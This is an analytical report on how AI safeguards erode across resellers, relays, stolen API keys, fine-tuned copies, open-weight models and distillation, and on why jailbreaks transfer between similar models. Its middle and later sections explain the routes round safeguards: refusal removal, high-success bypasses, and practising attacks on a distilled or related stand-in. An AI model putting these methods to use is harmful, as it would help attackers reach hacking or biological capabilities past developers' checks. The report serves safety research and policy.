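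In a trial on six services that the team set up itself, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest listings would produce about one false alarm, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven alarms, although the trial covered only three of the advertised models. It is less certain which models the sellers used instead. Two services' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model, yet scored within 8 percentage points of the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, where a model that small should do far worse. Perhaps the match was wrong, or the services sent different requests to different models.

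The right model can still behave differently when accessed through a reseller. The model at all three services matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it answered only about 37% of the questions on a medical licensing test correctly, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

This makes shadow APIs a bad place to test safety. The team tried four known jailbreak methods on official and shadow services and had another model score the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. With one method, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 at Google and roughly 0.67 through the shadow services, so a researcher who relied on them would have thought Google's model safer than it was. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.01 at OpenAI and 0.05 at one shadow service, so a researcher using that service could report a jailbreak that barely works on the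 real model. The underestimate is the bigger worry, since the overestimate in this example was only 0.04.

An attacker faces the same uncertainty. Someone who pays for GPT-5 and gets a small open-weight model has found a weakly protected deployer, but the model isn't capable enough for the attack. Paying more doesn't guarantee a capable model, because the team found no link between a service's prices and how much accuracy its customers lost.

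Customers can also get a stronger model than they asked for. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, and presented the answers as Kimi's. The customers did not know they were using Claude, and Anthropic could learn nothing reliable about them from the accounts.

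### Relays and stolen keys

A relay that supplies the real model is more useful to an attacker. Anthropic investigated an account opened with a randomly generated email address and run through anonymizing servers in the United States. The account was a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application focused on weakening a virus, and Anthropic's classifiers let it through. Anthropic doesn't say that the researcher meant any harm.

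The relay hid this customer's identity from Anthropic, though the request still went through Anthropic's own classifiers like anyone else's. To Anthropic, a scientist at a state-associated laboratory with access to live viruses looked like part of one busy account in the United States. When work could serve either medicine or weapons, the identity of the person asking may be the best evidence a provider has of its purpose.

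Stolen API keys also hide an attacker's identity. An API key is like a password that a company's software uses to reach a model, and whoever holds it can send requests in the company's name and at its expense. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'.

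In all these cases the keys came from Anthropic's customers, who had left them in public code or apps or lost them in a break-in. So a wrapper can be the weak point even if it filters every request perfectly, because an attacker who has its key can call the model directly and bypass the filter.

None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos, which the company attributes partly to those models' safeguards. This is encouraging, but the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable went on general sale only in June. The report is also limited to the misuse Anthropic found.

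### What binds a deployer

Developers rely mainly on contracts to keep safeguards in place when other companies sell access to their models. Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and, with temporary exceptions, retention rules apply to its strongest models on every cloud that offers them, so a cloud can't win customers by quietly dropping those terms. A wrapper needs Anthropic's agreement to promise its own customers zero retention on these models. Developers also forbid customers to resell their keys, and OpenAI warns that reselling access from unsupported countries may lead to suspension.

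The upstream company enforces these terms by cutting off whoever breaks them. This works well against a business with a name, a product and paying customers to lose, but badly against a relay. The operator of the virology platform was back within days of Anthropic's bans. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. Ansari rates twenty controls on models in use and finds commercial technology for fifteen of them, but considers none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

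Identity checks are meant to make it harder for banned users to return. Anthropic can require them when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Criminals can get around such checks at other kinds of company. One group in Anthropic's report mass-produced verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and set up fake verification pages where victims unknowingly completed real identity checks for the group. A thief with a working key can skip the check because the key's owner has already passed it.

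Trusted-access programmes use identity to decide who gets fewer safeguards. OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Daybreak, removes many of the filters that block hacking-related requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). It has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the person can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals must also meet account-security requirements that include hardware keys, which are small physical devices for logging in.

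Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, has had three tiers since October. Anthropic offers individuals only the Defense tier. On Amazon Bedrock, it accepts only customers who use its new system for customer-held logs. In July, an earlier version of the programme required applicants to turn on data retention.

The developers enforce these programmes themselves and can withdraw access. But each programme creates a deployment that is less protected by design, which makes an approved account more attractive to thieves than an ordinary one. Restricted models already attract criminals. Someone who had stolen keys from an AI vendor then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The attacker's stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but the attempt failed.

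The law adds few duties for companies further down the chain. The EU's AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on the developer. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Ansari notes that this threshold does not depend on how anyone runs the model afterwards. A company that substantially modifies a model can take on some of the developer's duties, but the European Commission's guidance measures modification by computing power. This suits fine-tuning but, as Abraham and Bucknall observe, misses many other changes. For example, a host that switched off a content filter would use no training compute.

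California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has a similar focus. Ristea and Mavroudis say it requires model providers to assess systemic risks and to disclose and justify substantial modifications. The European Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and California's attorney general enforces SB 53. A wrapper that trains nothing largely escapes both sets of developer duties, though it may have other duties, for instance if it sells a medical product. Relay operators may already be breaking several laws. Zhang and colleagues say that shadow sellers violate Chinese regulations as well as the developers' terms, but regulators must find these sellers before they can enforce the rules.

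Abraham and Bucknall propose closing part of the gap by requiring companies to disclose every change to their classifiers, standing instructions or routing within a fixed period. These disclosures would cover the layers where deployers differ, and customers and regulators could see which services had weakened their protection. Attackers could see this too, so the details of some changes might need to go only to a regulator.

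### The case for looser access

Many customers have good reasons to want fewer safeguards. Some of the businesses that Anthropic consulted must notify all their own customers and update contracts whenever another company starts holding their data. Rules also limit who may read privileged legal material or reports on drug safety, so even a well-meaning reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to read them. Storing prompts also adds to the data that could be stolen.

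Strict filters also block legitimate requests. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* quotes a joke that Fable 5 wouldn't explain how babies are made, even after Anthropic had narrowed its biology filter. In practice, the filter hurt people trying to understand a symptom or a lab result. Anthropic defends starting with a broad filter because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks sometimes flag legitimate defensive security work.

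Strictness can also push honest users towards the worst-protected services. Most of the researchers covered by the shadow API study worked in places such as China, where official access is restricted, and seem to have only wanted to finish a paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers offer academic prices, sponsored access and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the queries. With fewer honest customers, relays would earn less, and the remaining traffic would be easier to recognize as suspicious.

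This argument supports looser filters and stronger privacy for people the deployer can identify, but it gives much weaker support to anonymous access. Anthropic found that a researcher had used Claude to build a library of venom toxins. The researcher was looking for new painkillers, but the same library could help someone design a paralysing agent, and a classifier can't reliably tell which the user intends. Anthropic similarly concluded that it could safely offer its strongest biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. A hospital laboratory with few filters, known staff and good records could be safer than a relay whose anonymous customers face every filter Anthropic has.

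## Fine-tuned copies and open-weight models

Wrappers and relays pass requests to a model that its developer has trained to refuse some of them, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 5,000 old discharge letters so that it will write new ones in the house style. Every example pairs a request for a letter with the finished letter, so the training never includes a refusal. It also adjusts parameters that produce the model's refusals elsewhere, so the model may become more likely to comply with requests in general. The hospital probably won't notice, because its staff never ask for anything the model should refuse.

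Refusals are easy to lose because developers mostly add them near the end of training, when the model already has its knowledge and skills. Weakening them only requires changing which requests the model answers, not teaching it anything new. Removing them deliberately is also cheap for this reason. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu).

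If the hospital fine-tunes through a company's service, the provider can check the letters beforehand, test the fine-tuned model and keep running its own classifiers on every request. Checking the letters wouldn't help much here, because each one is harmless and the problem is the lack of refusals in the set. Testing could reveal the damage, and the classifiers could still block dangerous answers that the model no longer refuses to give.

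If the hospital downloads an open-weight model instead, it has the advantage that patient records never leave its computers. But nobody outside the hospital tests its copy or monitors how people use it. A careful hospital can run the tests itself, while an attacker who removed the refusals on purpose has no reason to.

### Whether open models are capable enough

A model without safeguards is of little use to an attacker if it isn't capable enough to carry out the task. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and estimates of the gap depend on what the tests cover.

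*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking ability is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cybersecurity index in October, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had put the gap in general ability at four months.

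Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Public tests may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming test and 42% on a private one, compared with 87% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.8.

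Attackers care less about average scores than about whether a model can do a particular job. In July, the two institutes had Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the full attack in one of its ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

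The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the models a way in. K3 was therefore capable enough to attack small, weakly defended networks, but the test provides little evidence about how it would do against well-defended ones. On a harder kind of task, K3 was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and it never managed to use any of them to run code of its own choosing. The best US models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

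Two months later, an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could do this kind of work. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because it could build complete attacks. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a working attack on a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. One researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

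By September, an open model was good enough for an attacker who had wanted Mythos Preview's abilities in April. Closed models had improved in the meantime, so that attacker might still have lacked the newest ones' abilities.

The evidence on biology is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested. But CAISI scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a long, confident answer would have counted as dangerous even if it was wrong.

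### How often open models refuse

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits on ten tasks without any malicious framing. It also refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A real attacker is unlikely to announce a criminal purpose, so tests that use openly malicious requests can make a model look safer than it is.

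Other open models have done no better. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the joint British and American tests. According to an article in Just Security, a DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking and online scams.

A very low compliance rate can be misleading. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple bypass.

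In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which benefits from that comparison, but CAISI's results on refusals also favour US models.

CAISI's refusal tests compare GLM-5.2, running without a host's filters, with closed models that have their usual safeguards on. This is a reasonable test of what an attacker faces, because someone who runs the open model privately encounters no filters, though it would be an unfair test of refusal training. All these figures also understate how easily someone can misuse an open model, because the tests leave its refusal training in place. CAISI calls its own results a lower bound for this reason.

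### What a few months are worth

If open models match a closed model after six months, a safeguard on the closed model can keep its abilities from most attackers for about that long. After that, a determined attacker can use the open model instead, though the safeguard still deters people who don't bother to switch. By then the developer probably has a newer model to protect, so a company that guards each new model well can keep roughly the last six months of progress from most attackers.

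Defenders can use that time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations before comparable models were widely available, and Fasano and colleagues say those organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If fixes reach users slowly, defenders can lose their head start, and the published fixes can show attackers where the flaws are.

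*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this race. Selected defenders get a model early and take time *T*<sub>P</sub> to put protection in place. Capable attackers get a comparable model after time *T*<sub>S</sub>, and the developer releases the model to everyone at time *τ*. The defenders have a useful head start only if *T*<sub>P</sub> is shorter than both *T*<sub>S</sub> and *τ*.

Suppose that defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per year and attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of *λ*, with the chance of each event staying constant over time. The probability that the defenders finish first is then

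*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>).

Commey's baseline for *λ* is 0.95, which means attackers wait a little over a year on average. The lags above suggest the wait may be closer to six months, so the table shows both. The defenders' speeds are made up.

| Defenders' average time and release date | Attackers wait about a year | Attackers wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, public release after six months | 52% | 43% |
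| Six months, no public release | 68% | 50% |
| Three months, public release after six months | 74% | 63% |

In this example, halving the time it takes to deploy repairs helps more than withholding the model forever. Attackers can get a substitute elsewhere, so the developer controls only one of the two deadlines.

Once a capable open model exists, price adds little further delay. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model did not get as far.

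### Learning from another company's model

A developer can also shorten the lag through distillation, which means training its model (the student) to imitate the answers a stronger model (the teacher) gives to a large set of prompts. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

In distillation, the student model learns only from the material it receives. Answers to programming questions contain few refusals, and no training material can include the teacher's classifiers, identity checks or monitoring. The student's developer has to provide all of these again. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can increase dangerous biology or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges have little to do with either subject, because the student picks up general reasoning skills.

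In September 2026, Anthropic reported unauthorized distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
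| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so comparing them can mislead. DeepSeek averaged over 860,000 exchanges a day, several times Moonshot's average. The other two companies used intermediaries to get Claude's answers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller behind a shell company, apparently to collect customers' conversations with US models.

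Zhipu's campaign is the most relevant to the weakest-deployer problem. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the company wanted a US model's solutions to hacking challenges. It first tried Claude Fable, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to another US developer's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says they chose both models specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker.

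Anthropic says it observed an attacker move from one model to another in this case, which nobody had shown in the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak. The consequences may also have spread further than in an ordinary case of substitution, because Zhipu later released GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. People who use it for hacking may be benefiting from the failure of another company's safeguards months earlier.

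It is unclear how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from this campaign. Zhipu has its own engineers and training data, and Anthropic did not publish a comparison of GLM-5.3 with and without the copied material. A model trained by distillation could also learn to imitate solutions without learning to find new ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did poorly on the hardest hacking tasks.

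Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to companies using it covertly, on an industrial scale and through fraudulent accounts. This disagreement is mostly about permission, but permission would not solve the safety problem. If Anthropic licensed Claude's answers to Zhipu, the resulting model would still lack Claude's safeguards, and Zhipu would have to add its own.

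Anthropic now summarizes Claude's reasoning, which makes copied answers less useful for training, and runs classifiers to detect large-scale extraction. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to a company instead of banning them one at a time. These measures protect Claude's answers, but they do less for everyone else if equally useful answers are easier to collect from another provider, as Zhipu's switch shows.

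### Protection inside the weights

A developer that plans to publish a model can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it by filtering harmful material from the training data. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this filtering resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. This makes sense because a few examples can restore a model's willingness to answer, while teaching it a subject it never learned takes much more work.

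Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. It should work best when the dangerous material is fairly separate from everything else, as some laboratory methods are. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model good at programming. A user can give a filtered model some of the missing documents, though reading them doesn't replace everything training would have taught.

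Another approach is to train a model so that later fine-tuning has less effect. OpenAI used some protective techniques on its open-weight gpt-oss models, then tried to fine-tune them for harmful purposes and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is a better test than checking whether the published model refuses harmful requests. But other researchers have disabled such protections by retraining models on harmful examples, and Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to measure how well the protections would work against real attackers.

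According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and deliberately weakened this ability before the planned release of the weights. If that worked, the model could comply with almost every harmful request after a bypass and still be bad at hacking. The 99.4% figure measures how often the model helped, not how useful the help was. It matters more whether someone can restore the lost skill with a little fine-tuning.

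Z.ai also delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic's researchers still got past the safeguards most of the time with simple techniques. The delay may have given defenders some extra weeks, but the safety work did little to stop misuse.

### What a host can add

The largest open models are hard to run at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a model in the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, it would need about three terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people who want to use such a model will therefore need a host, which can screen their requests, keep records and close their accounts. A host's safeguards can prevent misuse by many people even though the weights are public.

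A host's filters won't stop someone who rents the hardware and runs an open-weight model without them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers for its tests, and a criminal group with enough money and expertise could do the same.

CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own service and other companies' services might give different results, especially on safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model, which is useful because only the model's own refusals carry over when another host runs the weights.

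Sites that distribute models can help too. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, can remove versions altered for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

### The dispute over release

The argument for withholding or delaying the release of powerful models' weights is that a mistaken release can't be undone. A company can repair a closed model's safeguards, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pilot test in which almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, despite the models' guardrails. According to the article, guardrails on all open-weight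 models can probably be removed, so releasing a dangerous one could be catastrophic and irreversible.

Withholding weights is a weakest-link problem, because a single developer that publishes a capable enough model makes the others' restraint ineffective. That developer may be in another country. The Just Security article recommends that the United States test Chinese models and act directly to degrade China's AI developers. That might slow some releases, but it would not affect models people have already downloaded.

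Others want developers to release weights because defenders need them. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused its requests. Defenders can run an open model privately, keep sensitive records in-house and continue using it if a provider changes its rules.

Commey puts numbers on this argument. With his baseline figures, if the developer withholds the model, capable attackers have a 61% chance of getting a substitute within a year, and ordinary defenders have a 50% chance. Releasing the model would therefore give more new capability to ordinary defenders than to capable attackers. But amateurs who could not get a substitute would gain the most. The case for release is strong if sophisticated groups do most of the harm, and much weaker if large numbers of amateurs do. Commey's rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies he compares is best under some choice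 of rates.

Another response is to assume that the capabilities will spread and prepare for it. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that it was already too late to reserve powerful hacking abilities for well-meaning users. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the longer-term case that, as training costs fall, governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers to control who has a given capability. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

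Bernardi and colleagues describe three points at which society can reduce the harm. For example, an attacker might use AI to write an email that tries to trick an employee into revealing a password. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private, and less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful attack, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. These measures don't depend on which model wrote the email, so they work just as well if the attacker switches to the least protected one.

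The main difficulty is getting someone to pay for such measures, because their benefits are spread widely and each company has a reason to leave the cost to others. Bengio and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for projects to protect society's systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. They also found little evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI-related risks.

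The case for preparation is strongest in hacking, because an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview within about five months and the people responsible for vulnerable software can repair it. Withholding a model is still worthwhile if they use the delay to make those repairs. Defending against biological attacks is slower because new vaccines and treatments take time to develop and distribute, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to withhold models with dangerous biological abilities, or to filter the relevant material out before training, than to withhold models that are only good at finding bugs.

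## Whether a jailbreak found on one deployment works on another

An attacker who has no use for a weak model's answers may still be able to practise on it. In the made-up example of the strong and weak services, practice on the weak one cut the cost of getting past the strong one from 80 to 30. Whether a real attacker could save that much depends on what the two deployments have in common.

Two deployments might run the same model behind different filters. For example, Microsoft puts a default content filter in front of GPT-5, and OpenAI's own API does not. A prompt that overcomes the model's refusal training on one deployment should usually do so on the other, because the refusal training is the same. But an attacker who can use the less protected deployment rarely needs the prompt to work on the other, since the weaker one already offers the same capabilities. Practising there makes sense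 only if the other deployment has something extra, such as access to a particular bank's records.

The weak deployment might instead run a relative of the target, such as a model distilled from it or the public model that a hospital fine-tuned to make it. It might also run an unrelated model from another developer. Transfer from an unrelated model would be the most valuable to attackers, because the best-guarded models are often far more capable than any they can use freely. But attackers can also learn the least about the target from an unrelated model.

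| The weak deployment runs | What practice there can reveal | What stays hidden | Why not just use the weak deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | Prompts that get past its refusal training | How the other deployment's classifiers react | Often no reason, unless the other has extra tools or data |
| A relative | Weaknesses the two models share | The effects of any separate training, and the classifiers | It may be less capable |
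| An unrelated model | Prompts that work on many models | Weaknesses particular to the target, and the classifiers | It is often much less capable |

### Text attacks that transferred and image attacks that didn't

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search on open-weight models that found strings of text that made the models comply with harmful requests. The strings, mostly nonsense to a human reader, also worked on closed models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts made on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

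The transfer of jailbreaks from open-weight models to closed ones was worrying because anyone can run an open-weight model in private. An attacker can fail thousands of times on it without any company noticing, and the closed model's provider sees only the finished prompt.

Transfer turned out to be unreliable, however. Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can try to alter a picture until it makes the model comply. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. The altered pictures generally failed on models other than those they were made for. They transferred partially between models that started out identical and differed only in some later training.

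According to the follow-up study *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the difference arises because models receive text in a shared form, as fragments of words, but each vision-language model has its own component for turning a picture into internal numbers. A picture that exploits one model's internal numbers may therefore not work on another model.

An earlier version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), tested this explanation on both text-only and vision-language models. Attacks on the internal numbers of text-only models jailbroke those models but did not transfer, while text attacks on vision-language models did. Vision-language models are therefore still vulnerable to transfer despite the failure in 2024, because an attacker can use text on them too.

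### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict when a jailbreak will transfer. They used 20 open-weight models from three families (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in all. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

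A model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so the study uses two measures. If a prompt's ten answers score *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, then

strength = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10

success = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*₁₀).

Suppose a model refuses a prompt seven times, scoring 0 each time, and its other three answers score 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The strength is 2 / 10 = 0.2, but the success is 1. Someone who tried the prompt once would probably see a refusal and conclude that the model was safe. Nearly one prompt in five had both a 0 and a 1 among its ten answers.

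The team also needed a measure of how alike two models are. Inside a model, each prompt becomes a long list of numbers called a representation, and prompts that the model treats as similar get similar numbers. The researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for each prompt, the 100 others whose representations were closest to it. If *G*<sub>A</sub> is the full set of these neighbour links in model A and *G*<sub>B</sub> is the set in model B, then

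similarity = |*G*<sub>A</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>B</sub>| / |*G*<sub>A</sub> ∪ *G*<sub>B</sub>|,

which is the number of links the models share divided by the number that appear in either.

In a small example with three neighbours instead of 100, model A's closest prompts to "How do I boil an egg?" are about poaching eggs, cooking pasta and steaming rice. Model B's are about poaching eggs, cooking pasta and keeping hens. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so their similarity on this prompt is 0.5. Using harmless prompts keeps the measure independent of what each model refuses.

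Angell and his co-authors then checked how well a prompt's strength on one model, the source, predicted its success on another, the target. They counted a success score of at least 0.5 as a jailbreak. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that jailbroke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that didn't. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that the successful prompt was always the stronger one. A practising attacker faces a similar problem in choosing which of many candidate prompts to try on the real target.

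Transfer was easier to predict between more similar models. None of the very similar pairs had poor transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also had good transfer. An attacker with a model very similar to the target could therefore expect it to be useful for finding jailbreaks, while a developer can't assume its model is safe just because it is unlike the others.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that it gets stronger as models grow. The evidence for that is weak because only six of the models are that large, and three of those are versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The six form only 15 different pairs, although the study counts each pair twice, once in each direction, to reach its total of 380.

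### Copying harmless answers

Similar models might share jailbreaks for a reason other than their similarity, such as having received the same safety training from one company. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues made models more similar by distillation. They trained three student models only on answers that teachers from other families gave to harmless instructions, along with the students' own refusals so that they would keep refusing openly harmful requests.

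Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The two models shared about 44 of a typical prompt's 100 nearest neighbours before the training and about 59 after it. For the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

In all three cases, the prompts that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher. This held at every cutoff for "strong" from 0.5 to 0.9. New jailbreaks developed on the distilled students also worked better on the teachers than those developed on the original students.

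A filter for dangerous questions can't prevent someone from building a better stand-in for the teacher model, because each request they send to its provider is harmless. The companies that ran the large distillation campaigns against Claude wanted its abilities, but they may also have made their models more useful for developing attacks on Claude.

Nobody has shown that this happened. The limited evidence on one of the models points the other way, since the simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3 never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. However, distillation might help explain the 2023 results. Vicuna's makers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, and the prompts worked best on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

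The experiment covers only three student-teacher pairs, each with one training set-up. Similarity levelled off early in training, while transfer followed a somewhat different course, so overlap between neighbours doesn't capture everything that affects transfer. All 20 models date from 2024 and handle only text, and the largest is far smaller than a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has three trillion parameters. Each test was a single exchange, with no classifier in front of the model.

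The version published in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character transfer far more often than those that use ciphers. Its explanation is that ordinary language relies on representations that many models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of one model. Cipher jailbreaks may also transfer less often because some small models can't decode the request.

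### Weaknesses that run in the family

A fine-tuned model inherits weaknesses from the model it started as. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, developed jailbreaks on several publicly released models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. A jailbreak worked much better on versions of the model it was developed on than on versions of other models. The team could also predict which jailbreaks would transfer by looking only at the released model's internal representations.

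If a hospital fine-tunes a downloaded model and offers it to patients through a well-guarded website, an attacker can still test jailbreaks on the public original, and the failed attempts will not appear in the hospital's logs. Keeping its own version secret therefore protects the hospital less than it might expect. Tan and colleagues developed a lightweight defence that reduces the transfer of jailbreaks from the original to the fine-tuned model without making the fine-tuned model less useful.

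Before *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), it was unclear how closely two models must be related for a jailbreak found on one to work on the other. The researchers compared 150 small models with known ancestry. They began with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They pretrained three models on each of 25 collections, starting each run with different random numbers. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order.

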